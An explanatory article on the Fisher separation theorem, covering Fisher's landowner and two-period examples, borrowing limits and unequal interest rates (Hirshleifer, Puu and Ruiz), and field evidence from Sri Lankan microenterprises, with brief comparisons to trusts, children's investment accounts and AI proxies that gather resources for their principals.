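# The Fisher separation theorem and investing for people whose preferences are unknown

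## The problem of investing for someone without knowing what they want

The Fisher separation theorem is a result in financial economics named after the American economist Irving Fisher, whose best-known statement of it dates from 1930. It bears on whether a company manager, a trustee or an AI system can invest well for other people without asking what they want, when those people may want different things or may not yet know.

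If everyone can borrow and lend freely at the same market interest rate, a firm's best investment is the one with the highest present value at that rate, regardless of what its owners want to consume or when. Owners who want their money earlier or later than the investment pays out can borrow or lend to change the timing.

If the theorem's conditions hold, a manager can choose the best investments for the owners without knowing what they want. The manager needs to know what each project will pay and what the market rate is. Smith (1996), in *Fisher Separation and Project Valuation in Partially Complete Markets*, concluded that investors with very different preferences can share a project and hand it to a manager who knows nothing about those preferences, and they will all agree on what the manager should do. Economists call that agreement unanimity. An investment choice is preference-independent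 if it is best for every owner, whatever the owner plans to do with the proceeds.

### Investing for strangers

Rau (2023), in *Understanding NPV*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, illustrated the manager's difficulty with a firm that must choose between a project that pays off in fifty years and one that pays off in two. Some shareholders are pensioners and others are young business graduates. The manager could side with the majority, but managers seldom know who their shareholders are, and it is unclear how much extra weight a big institution should get. Rau gives Fisher's answer, which is that the manager can ignore the shareholders' preferences and pick the project with the higher value today.

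Warren Buffett made a related point in the 2012 annual report of his company, Berkshire Hathaway. The figures are in the CFA Institute's *Do Dividends Create Shareholder Value?* (2013). Buffett imagined a company with two equal owners and a net worth of $2 million, on which it earns 12% a year. Buyers will always pay 125% of net worth for its shares. In one version, the company pays out a third of its earnings as dividends. In the other, it reinvests everything, and an owner who wants cash sells 3.2% of their shares each year. After ten years, the owner who sold shares has a stake worth $2.8 million, while an owner who received dividends has one worth $2.7 million. The owner who sold has also drawn slightly more cash. An owner who wants no cash doesn't sell. The advantage depends on the numbers Buffett chose, because if the company earns 9% instead of 12%, selling shares brings more cash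 but leaves a smaller stake. At either rate, the owners can arrange their own incomes around a single company policy, provided they can always sell at a fair price.

Trustees have a harder version of the problem, because a trust may owe its income to one person and its capital to another. The first beneficiary would like bonds that pay interest now, and the second would like shares that grow. Many American states now let the trustee invest for the best overall return and then move money between income and capital. *Net Income with Make-Up Charitable Remainder Unitrusts* (Batson, 2012) traces this rule to a model law of 1997. In an example from the official comment to the Colorado Code's *Trustee's Power to Adjust* (2022), a trustee takes over a portfolio of 20% stocks and 80% bonds and decides that an even split would suit the trust better, but the change will reduce interest and dividends.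 The trustee may then transfer cash from capital to income to make up the first beneficiary's share. Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, described a 2024 Massachusetts case in which a trustee had done much the same after years of investing for growth.

This looks a lot like Fisher's separation, though the drafters' stated concern was fairness between beneficiaries. Colorado's trustees must still consider who the beneficiaries are, their circumstances and how much cash they need.

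Asking young children would not reveal what they will want their money for as adults. On October 1, 2026, the US government automatically enrolled 60 million children in investment accounts called Trump Accounts, bringing the total to 70 million (Greene, 2026, *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts*). By December 1 the accounts held more than $9 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). The government puts in the first $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 through 2028. The money is for use after the child turns 18, and a baby born this year has no view yet on whether to spend it on a degree, a house or a business. The Treasury gave every child the same starting investment, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies, with a choice of four other index funds to come later (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces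 Investment Lineup for Trump Accounts*).

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, hope that AI could do something similar for people in general. Each person or group (the principal) would have an AI proxy that holds, invests or gathers resources for them. People may need a long time to work out what they value, and other actors may be gaining wealth and power in the meantime, so the proxy would gather resources now and the principal would decide later how to use them. The researcher Paul Christiano developed this hope in what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Alignment writers rarely, if ever, cite Fisher's theorem, so the comparison is an inference, but it seems fair because in both cases someone has to acquire resources well before knowing what they are for.

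### Interest, patience and markets

A rate of interest is the price of having money sooner. Rau's lecture has two castaways who live on potatoes, and a banker who arrives on their island and offers to take 10 potatoes now and return 11 next season. The rate is 10%, so 11 potatoes next season are worth 10 today. Ten is their present value. More generally, at an interest rate *r*, a payment of *C* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of

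*C* / (1 + *r*)^*t*

and the present value of a series of payments is the sum of the present values of each. Subtracting what the project costs gives its net present value, the NPV of Rau's title.

Suppose that Rau's two projects cost the same, that the short one pays $100 after two years and that the long one pays $1,000 after fifty. At 5% interest the short project has a present value of about $91 and the long one about $87. Even a graduate saving for old age is better off with the short project, because the graduate can lend the $100 at 5% for the remaining forty-eight years and end up with about $1,040. At 4% interest the long project is worth about $141 today and the short one about $92, so the pensioners should want the long project too, since they can sell their shares in it for more. The better project therefore depends heavily on the interest rate, but it is the same for shareholders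 of all ages.

Time preference, which Fisher sometimes called impatience, is how strongly a person prefers consumption now to consumption later. Someone who would give up $100 today only for at least $120 next year has a time preference of 20% a year, while someone who would accept $102 has a time preference of 2%. Rau's castaways differ in their time preference. The captain wants to eat now and would plant few potatoes, while the passenger wants plenty next season and would plant many. Before the banker comes, any compromise leaves each of them worse off than their own plan would. Once the banker is there, they both plant the same number. The captain borrows against the harvest, and the passenger eats little and lends the rest. Fisher's own argument has the same structure, but it concerns a landowner with several uses for one piece of land.

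The trick works only because the banker charges borrowers the same interest rate he pays savers. A capital market is frictionless when people can borrow, lend, buy and sell as much as they like at the market price, without fees. Merton (1977), in *On the microeconomic theory of investment*, explicitly assumes that investors face no restrictions on selling securities they do not own and that the borrowing rate equals the lending rate. Real banks charge borrowers more than they pay savers. If a bank pays savers 2% and charges borrowers 8%, a promise of $100 next year is worth about $98 today to someone with savings and about $93 to someone in debt, so a manager who serves both has no single present value to maximize. The children's accounts are even further from frictionless, because a family that badly needs the money when the child is nine has to wait nine more years for it.

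A price-taker is someone whose trades are too small to move market prices. A person who lends $1,000 in a bond market that handles billions every day gets the going rate without changing it. Fisher (1930), in *The Theory of Interest*, assumed that everyone is a price-taker. The assumption matters because a firm large enough to push up the interest rate by borrowing would help its owners who lend and hurt those who borrow. The owners would then have a reason unrelated to present value to disagree about the firm's plans.

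The theorem also depends on distinguishing production, consumption and financing decisions. A farmer who spends $100 on seed to grow a crop worth $130 next year has made a production decision, which is a choice of real investment. Fisher defined an investment opportunity as any way of changing one's future income other than borrowing, lending, buying or selling at the market rate. Borrowing $50 against the crop to take a vacation this summer is a consumption decision. How to pay for the seed is a financing decision. The usual statement of the theorem, as in the HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment*, has two parts: the production decision is independent of the owner's preferences, and it is independent of how the firm finances it.

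Fisher's theorem does not settle the portfolio decision, which is the choice of financial claims to hold given one's wealth. *Trump Accounts are now available for kids* (Ma, 2026) recounts how Buffett made this decision for his wife, instructing the trustee who will manage her inheritance to put 90% of the cash in a low-cost S&P 500 fund and 10% in short-term government bonds. The S&P 500 lost 37% in 2008, and how much a loss of that size matters depends on who suffers it and when they need the money. The index fund in the children's accounts may well be a sensible default, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is the best holding for every child.

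All the payments so far have been certain, and Fisher also set risk aside in this part of his argument. With risk, the circumstances in which a payment arrives matter as well as its timing, because a dollar is worth more to most people in a bad year than in a good one. Suppose a farm will earn $130 after a wet summer and $60 after a dry one. If the farmer can pay 40 cents today for a dollar that arrives only after a dry summer (economists call the 40 cents a state price), the farmer can swap wet-year money for dry-year money, much as a borrower swaps next year's money for this year's. Markets are complete when people can make such a trade for every future circumstance. Smith explains that the separation still holds in complete markets, so the manager can maximize market value without knowing what the owners prefer or what they expect to happen. Smith also points out that real markets are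 far from complete. The owner of an oil field can use futures contracts to hedge, at least in part, against a fall in the oil price, but has no security for hedging the cost of drilling.

### The conditions

Fisher called the assumption of free borrowing and lending "a violent one." He saw that people without access to a loan market might have to choose their investments partly by when they need the money. Later economists found more assumptions behind the result and, over several decades, worked out what happens when each fails.

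1. Everyone can borrow and lend any amount at the same interest rate. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer examined unequal rates in the 1950s. Hirshleifer (1958), in *On the Theory of Optimal Investment Decision*, concluded that the present-value rule then breaks down, by the account of Puu and Ruiz (2008), in *Investment decisions reconsidered*.
2. People can trade every risk that the investment carries. Complete markets are enough for this, and so is spanning, which means that some mix of existing securities reproduces the project's payoffs. Economists worked on this condition in the 1960s, among them Hirshleifer (1965), in *Investment Decision under Uncertainty*.
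3. The firm and its owners are price-takers. Economists who studied disagreements among shareholders took this up in the 1970s.
4. The owners can buy and sell everything they care about, in the amounts they want, at a market price. Agricultural economists worked out the consequences in the 1980s, for farm families who could not do so with their labor or their crops.
5. The owners care how much money the investment makes and are indifferent to how it makes it. The public argument over this goes back to the 1970s, but the formal economics came mostly in the 2010s.
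6. The manager really does maximize present value, and does not exploit knowing more than the owners do. The theory of such unequal information dates largely from the 1970s, and Rau gives it as the reason why no single investment rule suits every real firm.

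## Fisher's two choices, 1907 to 1930

The theorem comes from an example about a landowner, with no company or manager. The land would do about equally well as a farm, a forest or a mine, and the owner has to pick one. The best-known version is in chapter VI of *The Theory of Interest*, but Fisher (1907) had already used the same land and figures in *The Rate of Interest*. In both books the owner makes two choices. The first is what to do with the land, which is a production decision, and the second is when to consume the income.

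### The landowner

Farming brings in $450 a year forever. Forestry brings in nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, and from the fifth year on $500 a year forever. Mining brings in $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that, until the mine runs out after the tenth. Fisher chose these three labels only to make the example easier to picture. The same figures could describe three ways of making one product, some slower than others.

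At an interest rate of 5%, the mining income has a present value of $9,110, the farming income $9,000 and the forestry income $8,820, so the owner should mine. This holds even if the owner wants a steady income. The mine pays a lot at first and nothing after ten years, but the owner can lend out part of the early proceeds to spread the income over later years.

In the first year the owner keeps $455.50 of the $2,000 and lends the other $1,544.50 at 5%. The owner keeps the same amount each year through the eighth and lends the rest, which is $1,344.50 in the second year. In the ninth year the mine pays $400, so the owner takes $55.50 back from the earlier loans, and in the tenth year $255.50. By then the loans have grown into a fund of $9,110, which at 5% pays $455.50 a year forever, compared with the $450 a year the farm would have paid.

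An owner who would rather wait for a larger income can do the same with the forest's pattern. This owner lends everything for two years, keeps $310 in the third year and $413 in the fourth, and has $516 a year from then on.

| Year | The mine pays | Kept by an owner who wants a level income | The farm would pay | Kept by an owner who wants a later income | The forest would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
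| 1 | $2,000 | $455.50 | $450 | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,800 | $455.50 | $450 | $0 | $0 |
| 3 | $1,600 | $455.50 | $450 | $310 | $300 |
| 4 | $1,400 | $455.50 | $450 | $413 | $400 |
| 5 | $1,200 | $455.50 | $450 | $516 | $500 |
| 9 | $400 | $455.50 | $450 | $516 | $500 |
| 10 | $200 | $455.50 | $450 | $516 | $500 |
| 11 onward | $0 | $455.50 | $450 | $516 | $500 |

The level income is 1.2% larger than the farm's, which matches the gap between the mine's present value of $9,110 and the farm's $9,000. The copy of the forestry income is about 3.3% larger than the original, which also matches the gap in present value. Whatever pattern of income the owner prefers, the mine can pay for a larger version of it than the farm or the forest can.

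This works because a loan at the market rate does not change the present value of anyone's income, so lending and borrowing only move the owner between income streams that are all worth $9,110. Turning a farm into a mine does change the present value. Fisher described the first choice as between incomes of different market values, and the second as between incomes of the same market value. He wrote that in practice people usually make both choices together, and often arrange the loan first. His point was that an owner can work out the best use of the land without having made the second choice.

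Nearly all of this was in print by 1907. The earlier book has the three incomes, the conversion of the mining income into a larger copy of the forestry income, the phrase "double choice," and, in a footnote, the calculation of the level $455.50. In the 1930 preface, Fisher wrote that the new book began as a revision of the old one and that he had altered the theory "scarcely at all." He mostly wanted to correct a misunderstanding that arose after he popularized the word "impatience" for time preference. Many readers had concluded that he explained interest by impatience alone and had forgotten that investments produce things. So he looked for an equally catchy name for the productive side and chose "investment opportunity." He claimed little originality for the theory as a whole, and wrote that John Rae had foreshadowed every essential part of it in 1834.

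### The two-period proof

The landowner picks one use out of three, but most investors also have to decide how much to invest. Fisher's 1907 example is a farmer who owns a swamp. The first $100 spent on clearing and draining it raises the farmer's income by $25 a year, the second $100 by $15, the third by $10, the fourth by $5 and the fifth by $3. However impatient the farmer is, the time to stop is when the next $100 would earn more in a savings bank. If the interest rate is 5%, that is after the fourth $100, because the bank would pay $5 a year on the fifth and the swamp only $3. If the rate fell to 2%, the fifth would be worth spending too, even if the farmer had to borrow it.

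The modern proof uses the same argument with two periods, this year and next. An owner has wealth *w* today and invests an amount *I*, which produces *f*(*I*) next year. Each extra dollar invested adds less than the one before. The investment is assumed to be used up in production. The HET Website attributes this simplification to Fisher, and the economist Friedrich Hayek later criticized him for it.

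The owner can also borrow an amount *b* at the market rate *r*, or lend, in which case *b* is negative. Consumption this year is then

*c*₀ = *w* − *I* + *b*

and consumption next year is

*c*₁ = *f*(*I*) − (1 + *r*)*b*

Dividing the second line by 1 + *r* and adding it to the first makes the loan cancel out:

*c*₀ + *c*₁ / (1 + *r*) = *w* − *I* + *f*(*I*) / (1 + *r*)

The left side is the present value of everything the owner consumes. The right side is the owner's lifetime wealth, and it contains nothing about what the owner likes. If the right side is larger, the owner can consume more in both years, so an owner who cares about consumption in either year wants it to be as large as possible. It is largest when one more dollar of investment would add exactly one dollar of present value, which happens when

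*f*′(*I*) = 1 + *r*

Here *f*′(*I*) is the extra output next year from the last dollar invested. Every owner with the same opportunities and the same market rate should therefore invest the same amount. Preferences matter only afterwards, when the owner divides the wealth between the two years.

A company with many owners needs one more step. Suppose an owner has a share *s* of the company and other wealth *v*. That owner's lifetime wealth is

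*v* + *s* × [*f*(*I*) / (1 + *r*) − *I*]

The bracketed term is the company's net present value, which is the same for all the owners. So an owner with 1% of the shares and an owner with 60% both want the manager to choose the *I* that makes it largest. A manager who chooses that *I* has made a preference-independent investment.

### An example with two owners

Suppose that *f*(*I*) = 22√*I*, that the interest rate is 10% and that each owner starts with $150. The last dollar invested produces 11/√*I* next year. Setting this equal to 1.1 gives √*I* = 10, so the best investment is $100. It produces $220 next year, which is worth $200 today, and lifetime wealth is 150 − 100 + 200 = $250.

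After investing, each owner has $50 left. The impatient owner wants to consume $200 this year, so she borrows $150. Next year she repays $165 out of the $220 and has $55 to live on. The patient owner consumes only $20 this year and lends the other $30. Next year he gets back $33 and has $253. Both consumption plans have a present value of $250.

On a graph with this year's consumption on the horizontal axis and next year's on the vertical axis, both plans lie on a straight line from $250 on the horizontal axis to $275 on the vertical. Fisher called this the market line. Every point on it has the same present value, $250, which Fisher pointed out is where the line meets the horizontal axis. The line's distance from the origin depends on the owner's investment, and the owner chooses a point on the line according to their preferences.

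The impatient owner borrows more than the project costs. One could say that $100 of the loan paid for the investment and $50 for living expenses, or that the owner put $50 of savings into the investment and borrowed the rest. The best investment is $100 either way, so the financing does not affect the production decision.

Now suppose there is no market for loans and that the goods do not keep from one year to the next. An owner who invests *I* can consume only 150 − *I* this year and 22√*I* next year. The best investment then depends on the owner's preferences, so the example needs an assumption about them that it could do without before. A standard one is that the owner maximizes

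*a* ln *c*₀ + (1 − *a*) ln *c*₁

where *a* is the weight on this year. With a loan market, such an owner spends a fraction *a* of lifetime wealth on this year's consumption, so the choices above imply a weight of 0.8 for the impatient owner and 0.08 for the patient one. Without a loan market, the best investment is 150(1 − *a*)/(1 + *a*).

| | Invests | Consumes this year | Consumes next year | Present value of consumption at 10% |
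|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, with a market | $100 | $200 | $55 | $250 |
| Impatient, no market | $17 | $133 | $90 | $215 |
| Patient, with a market | $100 | $20 | $253 | $250 |
| Patient, no market | $128 | $22 | $249 | $248 |

Without a market for borrowing and lending, the impatient owner stops investing when another dollar would still produce $2.69, because this year's consumption has to come out of the same $150. The patient owner invests until the last dollar produces only 97 cents, because investing is the only way to provide for next year. No single amount of investment would suit both. If they could borrow and lend at 10%, they would agree on how much to invest, and each could buy exactly what they would have consumed without the market and have money left over. The impatient owner would have $35 left and the patient owner less than $2, so the market is worth much more to the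 impatient owner.

Fisher drew this comparison in an appendix to the 1907 book. In his diagram, one point marks the investment with the highest present value, another marks what the owner finally consumes, and a third marks what the owner would choose if "shut off from exchange." He stressed that nobody would aim for the first point unless they could then move to the second. Hirshleifer later described the two moves as a two-stage budget, according to the HET Website, and textbooks usually present them that way.

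### The market rate

The manager still has to know the market rate. In the two-owner example, the best investment rises to about $110 if the rate is 5% and falls to about $84 if it is 20%. The landowner's choice is even more sensitive. Fisher valued the three uses at three rates:

| | 5% | 4.5% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | **$9,110** | $9,280 | $9,450 |
| Farming | $9,000 | **$10,000** | $11,250 |
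| Forestry | $8,820 | $9,920 | **$11,300** |

The best use of the land changes twice as the interest rate falls from 5% to 4%. The farm overtakes the mine a little below 5%, and the forest overtakes the farm at about 4.2%. Lower rates favor the forest because so much of its income comes far in the future. A manager who uses the wrong rate may therefore choose the wrong use, though some mistakes cost little. At 4.5%, choosing the forest instead of the farm costs the owner $80 in present value, while choosing the mine costs $720.

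The interest rate depends on how patient people are. Fisher described the market as finding the rate by trial and error. Suppose the rate is 5%. The landowner digs a mine and has money to lend in the early years, and other people make their own best choices at that rate. If people want to lend more in total than they want to borrow, 5% is too high. At 4%, the landowner plants a forest instead and may need to borrow until the trees bring in income. If people now want to borrow more than they want to lend, 4% is too low. The market might settle at 4.5%, at which the landowner farms.

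So people's preferences do affect what happens to the land, through the interest rate. Everyone's patience taken together affects that rate, but a single owner's patience has almost no effect on it, so a manager can take the rate as given and ignore the owner's patience.

Fisher saw that the two choices are not separate for society as a whole, which limits the result. A person can change the timing of their income by borrowing or lending, but society has "no one outside to trade with." It can move income from one year to another only by changing what it does with its land, labor and machines.

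Suppose the two-owner example is extended to a closed community with five patient owners for every impatient one. At 10%, the five lend $30 each, the one borrows $150, and the market clears. Everyone invests $100. If all the owners were impatient, they would all want to borrow at 10%, so the rate would rise to about 169%. Each would then invest $17, just as they would without a market. If all of them were patient, the rate would fall to about −3% and each would invest $128. Someone choosing investments for the entire community would therefore need to know how patient its members are, or at least have a market rate that reflects their patience. This matters for AI systems that might gather resources for much of humanity at once.

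The 1907 book uses the railroad as a historical example. An investor with a profitable new invention can borrow against the expected returns and live better from the start. But somebody has to consume less while workers are laying track instead of growing food. Fisher concluded that borrowing only shifts this burden to those most willing to bear it.

### Risk and credit

The landowner knows what the farm, the forest and the mine will pay in every future year. Fisher called this version of his theory the second approximation (in the first, people could not change their investments) and dropped the assumption of certainty in the third. In the 1930 chapter on risk, owners still choose the investment with the highest present value, but to find it they have to judge how likely each payment is and make an allowance for caution. Two owners can value the same mine differently because they judge the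 chances differently or because one is more cautious, so the production decision again depends on who the owner is.

Fisher did not turn this part of the theory into equations. He wrote that people can calculate the odds in games of chance and in insurance but cannot measure most economic risks so easily. In 1907 he had compared the task to writing a formula for the path of a projectile in gusty wind.

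Risk also makes it harder to borrow, because lenders want security. Fisher explained that people can then change the timing of their income only up to the limit of their credit. That limit depends on the form of their wealth as well as the amount, since lenders readily accept some securities but advance only a small part of the value of others. The law also limits borrowing by preventing people from selling themselves into slavery to raise money, which Fisher thought protected some of them from ruin. But someone who has reached the limit may be willing to pay 25% a year to have money now when the market rate is 5%, and lending at 5% does not benefit that person.

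The 1930 book also discusses owners who are called "land poor." Fisher wrote that someone whose wealth is all in young forests, and who can't borrow against them, must starve or give up some of the land, however valuable the trees will be. The landowner facing a 4% interest rate could have the same problem, because forestry is the best use of the land at that rate but pays nothing for two years. Without savings or a loan, the owner may do better to farm, so an adviser would have to ask about the owner's circumstances before recommending anything.

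The chapter on risk has a similar case, in which a poor inventor stops investing in an invention, although another $100 would earn 25%, because nobody will lend the money at 5%. The inventor might still raise money by forming a company and selling shares. Fisher thought that business people with access to loan markets could, to a large extent, choose their investments by present value and adjust the timing of their income by borrowing and lending. But he also thought everyone was "somewhat hampered" by the difficulty of raising money.

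## Borrowing limits and unequal interest rates, 1958 to 2008

In the 1950s economists disagreed about whether a business should choose investments by their present value or by their internal rate of return, which is the interest rate at which a project would break even. Hirshleifer used Fisher's theory to resolve the dispute, and concluded that present value is the right criterion if everyone can borrow and lend at a single rate. He then analyzed cases where borrowers pay a higher rate than savers earn, where the interest rate rises with each further loan, and where lenders limit how much they will lend.

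### A different rate for each owner

Suppose savers in the two-owner example still earn 10%, but borrowers now pay 37.5%. Each owner still starts with $150, and an investment of *I* produces 22√*I* next year.

Nothing changes for the patient owner, who lends. He invests $100, where the last dollar earns 10%. The impatient owner borrows at 37.5%, so she would lose money by keeping a dollar in an investment that earns 20%. She invests $64, where the last dollar earns 37.5%.

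A third owner, less patient than he is and more patient than she is, might invest $81. The last dollar invested then earns 22%, and this owner would give up a dollar of consumption this year for $1.22 next year. Lending at 10% would pay too little and borrowing at 37.5% would cost too much, so this owner does neither.

| | Invests | Consumes this year | Consumes next year | Last dollar invested earns |
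|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient owner, who lends | $100 | $20 | $253 | 10% |
| Third owner, who does neither | $81 | $69 | $198 | 22% |
| Impatient owner, who borrows | $64 | $171 | $59 | 37.5% |

Juster and Shay (1964), in *A Geometrical Model for the Analysis of Consumer Investment Decisions*, restated Hirshleifer's analysis for households deciding whether to buy cars and other durable goods. They called someone who neither borrows nor lends a "Shakespearean," after the advice in *Hamlet*. A lender should value future money at the lending rate and a borrower at the borrowing rate, while a Shakespearean should use a personal rate somewhere between the two. A manager can't tell which rate to use without knowing how much the owner wants to consume this year, so the manager can't choose the investment before considering the owner's consumption.

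Hirshleifer thought that Kenneth Boulding, Paul Samuelson, Tibor Scitovsky, and Friedrich and Vera Lutz had all gone wrong, at least in part, by looking for a formula that would pick the best investments without reference to consumption. In a passage that Puu and Ruiz quote, he wrote that "no such search can succeed" if Fisher was right that people invest to spread their consumption over time.

One proposal was to use an average of the two rates. In the example, the average is 23.75%, which gives an investment of $79. That is too much for the impatient owner and too little for the patient one, but it costs each of them only about a dollar of lifetime wealth. Hirshleifer was right that no formula is best for everyone, but a compromise can cost the owners little when the returns on the last few dollars invested are close to the returns they want.

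The owners also disagree about only part of the investment. All three want to invest the first $64, because every dollar of it earns at least 37.5%, and none wants to invest more than $100. The next $36 produces an extra $44 next year. That is worth $40 today to the patient owner and $32 to the impatient one, so he gains $4 and she loses $4.

### When the loans run out

If nobody will lend to the impatient owner, she invests only $17, as she did when there was no loan market. The patient owner can still lend, so he still invests $100. A manager who invested $100 for her too would leave her with $50 to live on this year. By her own preferences, that is as bad as losing about 45% of her consumption in both years. When she could borrow at 37.5%, the same mistake cost her $4 out of $214.

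Most people can borrow, but only up to a limit. Suppose the impatient owner can borrow at 10%, but only up to $50. She borrows the full $50 and invests about $35, but stops there even though another dollar would earn about 85%, a rate no bank quotes. Juster and Shay concluded that the right rate for someone who has hit a borrowing limit is that person's own time preference, which may not match any market rate.

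Even an owner's own rate fails as a guide when the investment is all or nothing. Suppose that someone has $100 to live on this year and $100 next year, cares equally about both years and can't borrow. Money saved earns nothing. A machine costs $60 and will pay $90 next year, a return of 50%. Before buying it, this person would give up a dollar now for anything more than a dollar next year, so the machine seems worth buying. But buying it would leave $40 this year and $190 next year, and the person would then want almost $5 next year to give up another dollar now, far more than the $1.50 per dollar that the machine pays.

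By the formula from the two-owner example, this person is better off without the machine, while a more patient person who gave this year a weight of 0.3 would buy it. Juster and Shay found no discount rate that gives the right answer in every case of this kind. They added that many households keep savings as a reserve against emergencies. A household that spends the last of that reserve loses this protection as well as the interest, so two families with the same bank balance may reasonably make different decisions.

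Borrowing limits also reopened the debate about the internal rate of return. Cantor and Lippman (1983), in *Investment Selection with Imperfect Capital Markets*, studied how fast an investor's money can grow in the long run when borrowing is limited, and decided the debate in favor of the internal rate of return. Suppose one project turns $100 into $130 in a year, and another turns $100 into $200 in three years. At a market rate of 5%, one round of the quick project is worth $124 today and the slow project is worth $173. But an investor who has only $100 and can't borrow could do the quick project three times in a row and finish with about $220. Choosing the fastest growth still depends on the owner's preferences, because it suits only an owner who can leave the money invested. Someone who has to live on the proceeds may need a different project.

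Shareholders in a listed company can also get money early by selling some shares, as the owner in Buffett's example did. If savers who earn 10% elsewhere set the share price, even the impatient owner should want the company to invest $100, because that makes her shares worth the most. Unequal loan rates are therefore a bigger problem for farms, shops and family firms, whose owners can't easily sell a small stake.

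Finn (1976), in *Capital Rationing and Market Discount Rates*, made a related objection to models in which companies are short of capital while their shareholders can borrow freely, or the reverse. Finn argued that either everyone has access to a perfect capital market or nobody does. If shareholders could raise money at the market rate, they could presumably put it into the company, which would then have enough capital.

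### When owners still agree

The Swedish economist Tönu Puu thought that Hirshleifer had given up too soon. In 1964 Puu argued that owners can agree on an investment despite unequal interest rates if it is good enough or bad enough. His original proof was so messy that only part of it was translated from Swedish. Puu and Ruiz gave a cleaner proof in 2008 and complained that the whole argument had been largely forgotten, though about a hundred later works cite Hirshleifer's article.

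Suppose a one-year project costs $100 and the lending and borrowing rates are again 10% and 37.5%. An owner who pays for it out of savings gives up $110 next year, and an owner who borrows has to repay $137.50. Everyone should take the project if it pays more than $137.50, and nobody should if it pays less than $110. Between those amounts, the choice depends on the owner. Puu and Ruiz give the example of a project that returns 50%. Everyone should accept it when the lending and borrowing rates are 0% and 25%, and nobody should when they are 75% and 100%. At 40% and 60%, the owners disagree.

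Projects that last several years are more complicated, because the same owner may have savings one year and debts the next. Puu and Ruiz list every possible sequence of the two rates, of which there are four for a two-year project and 1,024 for a ten-year one. For each sequence they calculate the project's capital value, which is the total of its payments, with interest, on a chosen date. They prove that every owner, whatever their other income and time preference, prefers one project to another exactly when it has the higher capital value under every sequence.

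Checking the lending rate and the borrowing rate separately isn't enough. Suppose a quarry costs $100 to open, pays $250 after one year and costs $150 to clean up after two. The table shows how much the quarry adds to the owner's final bank balance, and how much it would add if it paid $275 instead of $250.

| First year | Second year | Quarry pays $250 | Quarry pays $275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | Savings | $4.00 | $31.50 |
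| Debts | Debts | $4.69 | $39.06 |
| Savings | Debts | $42.50 | $76.88 |
| Debts | Savings | −$26.25 | $1.25 |

At $250, the quarry is worth opening for an owner who always has savings and for one who is always in debt. But an owner who is in debt the first year and has savings the second loses money. This owner borrows $100 and repays $137.50 a year later out of the $250. The remaining $112.50 grows to $123.75 in the bank, which is not enough to cover the $150 cleanup. At $275, the quarry makes money under all four sequences, so a manager could open it without knowing the owner's finances or preferences.

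The proof works because the bank always gives a customer the worse of the two rates, the low one on savings and the high one on debts. Any other sequence of the two rates would leave the final balance the same or higher. So if an owner's plans balance at the rates the bank actually applies, they balance under every other sequence too.

Suppose the owner adds a project that leaves money over under every sequence. The owner's old plans and the new project together then leave money over under every sequence, including the one the owner will actually face, even if paying for the project pushes them from savings into debt. The owner can consume exactly what they would have consumed without the project and still have something left. If the project loses money under even one sequence, there could be an owner whose other income and spending put them in savings and debt in that order, and that owner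 should turn it down.

The same reasoning gives a shortcut that avoids calculating all 1,024 values. The manager can imagine running the project from an empty bank account, paying the high rate when the balance is negative and earning the low rate when it is positive. No other sequence of the two rates gives a lower final balance, so a project that ends with money in the account passes under every sequence. To choose between two projects, the manager applies the same test to the difference between their payments.

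In Fisher's landowner example, no single use of the land is best for every owner, even with rates as close as 4% for savers and 5% for borrowers. An owner with plenty of savings should plant the forest, which at 4% is worth slightly more than the farm. An owner with large and lasting debts should dig the mine, the most valuable use at 5%. An owner who has neither savings nor debts and wants a level income should choose the farm, which pays $450 a year. The mine's early proceeds, lent at 4%, would provide only about $378 a year. The forest would provide about $441, because the owner would have to borrow at 5% until the trees brought in enough.

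Puu and Ruiz assume that the owner can always borrow more at the higher rate, and that everyone knows the payments and interest rates in advance. If the owner can't always borrow more, even a wide margin may not be enough. For someone who can't borrow at all and needs today's money for food, a project that doubles it by next year may still be a bad choice. No return is high enough for every such owner, since someone could always be in more urgent need.

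### Giving capital to small firms

Fisher's theory can be tested by giving people money. Lintner (1967), in *Corporation Finance*, pointed out that in Fisher's perfect market a firm's profits and spare cash affect how much it borrows or lends, but not how much it invests at a given interest rate. An owner who received a gift would already have borrowed for every investment that returned more than the market rate, so would have no reason to put the gift into the business.

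De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008), in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*, tried this with 408 very small firms in Sri Lanka, such as grocery stores, bicycle repairers and lace makers. None had paid employees when the study began. The median firm had about 18,000 rupees ($180) of capital, excluding land and buildings. They chose 228 firms at random for grants of 10,000 or 20,000 rupees, half of them in cash and half in equipment or stock that the owner picked. They surveyed the firms every three months from 2005 to 2007.

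Owners who received cash could spend it on anything. By the next survey, they had put an average of 58% into the business and spent 5% on household consumption. After accounting for the owners' extra hours of work, de Mel and colleagues estimated that the added capital earned 4.6% to 5.3% a month, or 55% to 63% a year. Banks and microfinance lenders were charging about 12% to 20% a year after inflation. Returns so far above these rates are inconsistent with a theory in which owners invest until the last dollar earns the market rate.

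High returns could mean that owners couldn't borrow, or that cautious owners stopped investing early because they couldn't insure against a bad year. De Mel and colleagues tested both explanations by looking at which firms gained most from the grants. Profits rose more in households that owned less and in firms whose owners scored higher on measures of ability. A grant of 10,000 rupees raised monthly profits by 541 rupees on average, and by about 156 rupees more for each extra year of the owner's schooling. This is what one would expect if owners with good uses for money couldn't borrow it. The researchers also measured owners' caution using gambles for real money, and asked how uncertain they were about future sales. Neither caution nor uncertainty made a significant difference to the gains.

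Larger firms seem to face credit limits too. De Mel and colleagues cite a study by Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who studied changes in the rules about which Indian firms qualified for earmarked bank credit. Banerjee and Duflo estimated returns of 74% to 100% a year. Their estimate covers only firms that applied for credit, which probably have better uses for it than most firms do.

The Sri Lankan results are good evidence that investment depends on the owner's wealth. That is enough to break the separation, because a manager would have to know what the household owned before deciding how much to invest. The results are much weaker evidence that investment depends on preferences. Caution made no clear difference, and the researchers' model covers a single period, so impatience has no role in it. The theory predicts that an impatient owner with no credit will invest less than a patient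 one who is equally poor, but comparing rich households with poor ones can't test that. The effects of wealth and impatience may also be hard to tell apart, since impatience is one reason a household might have few savings.

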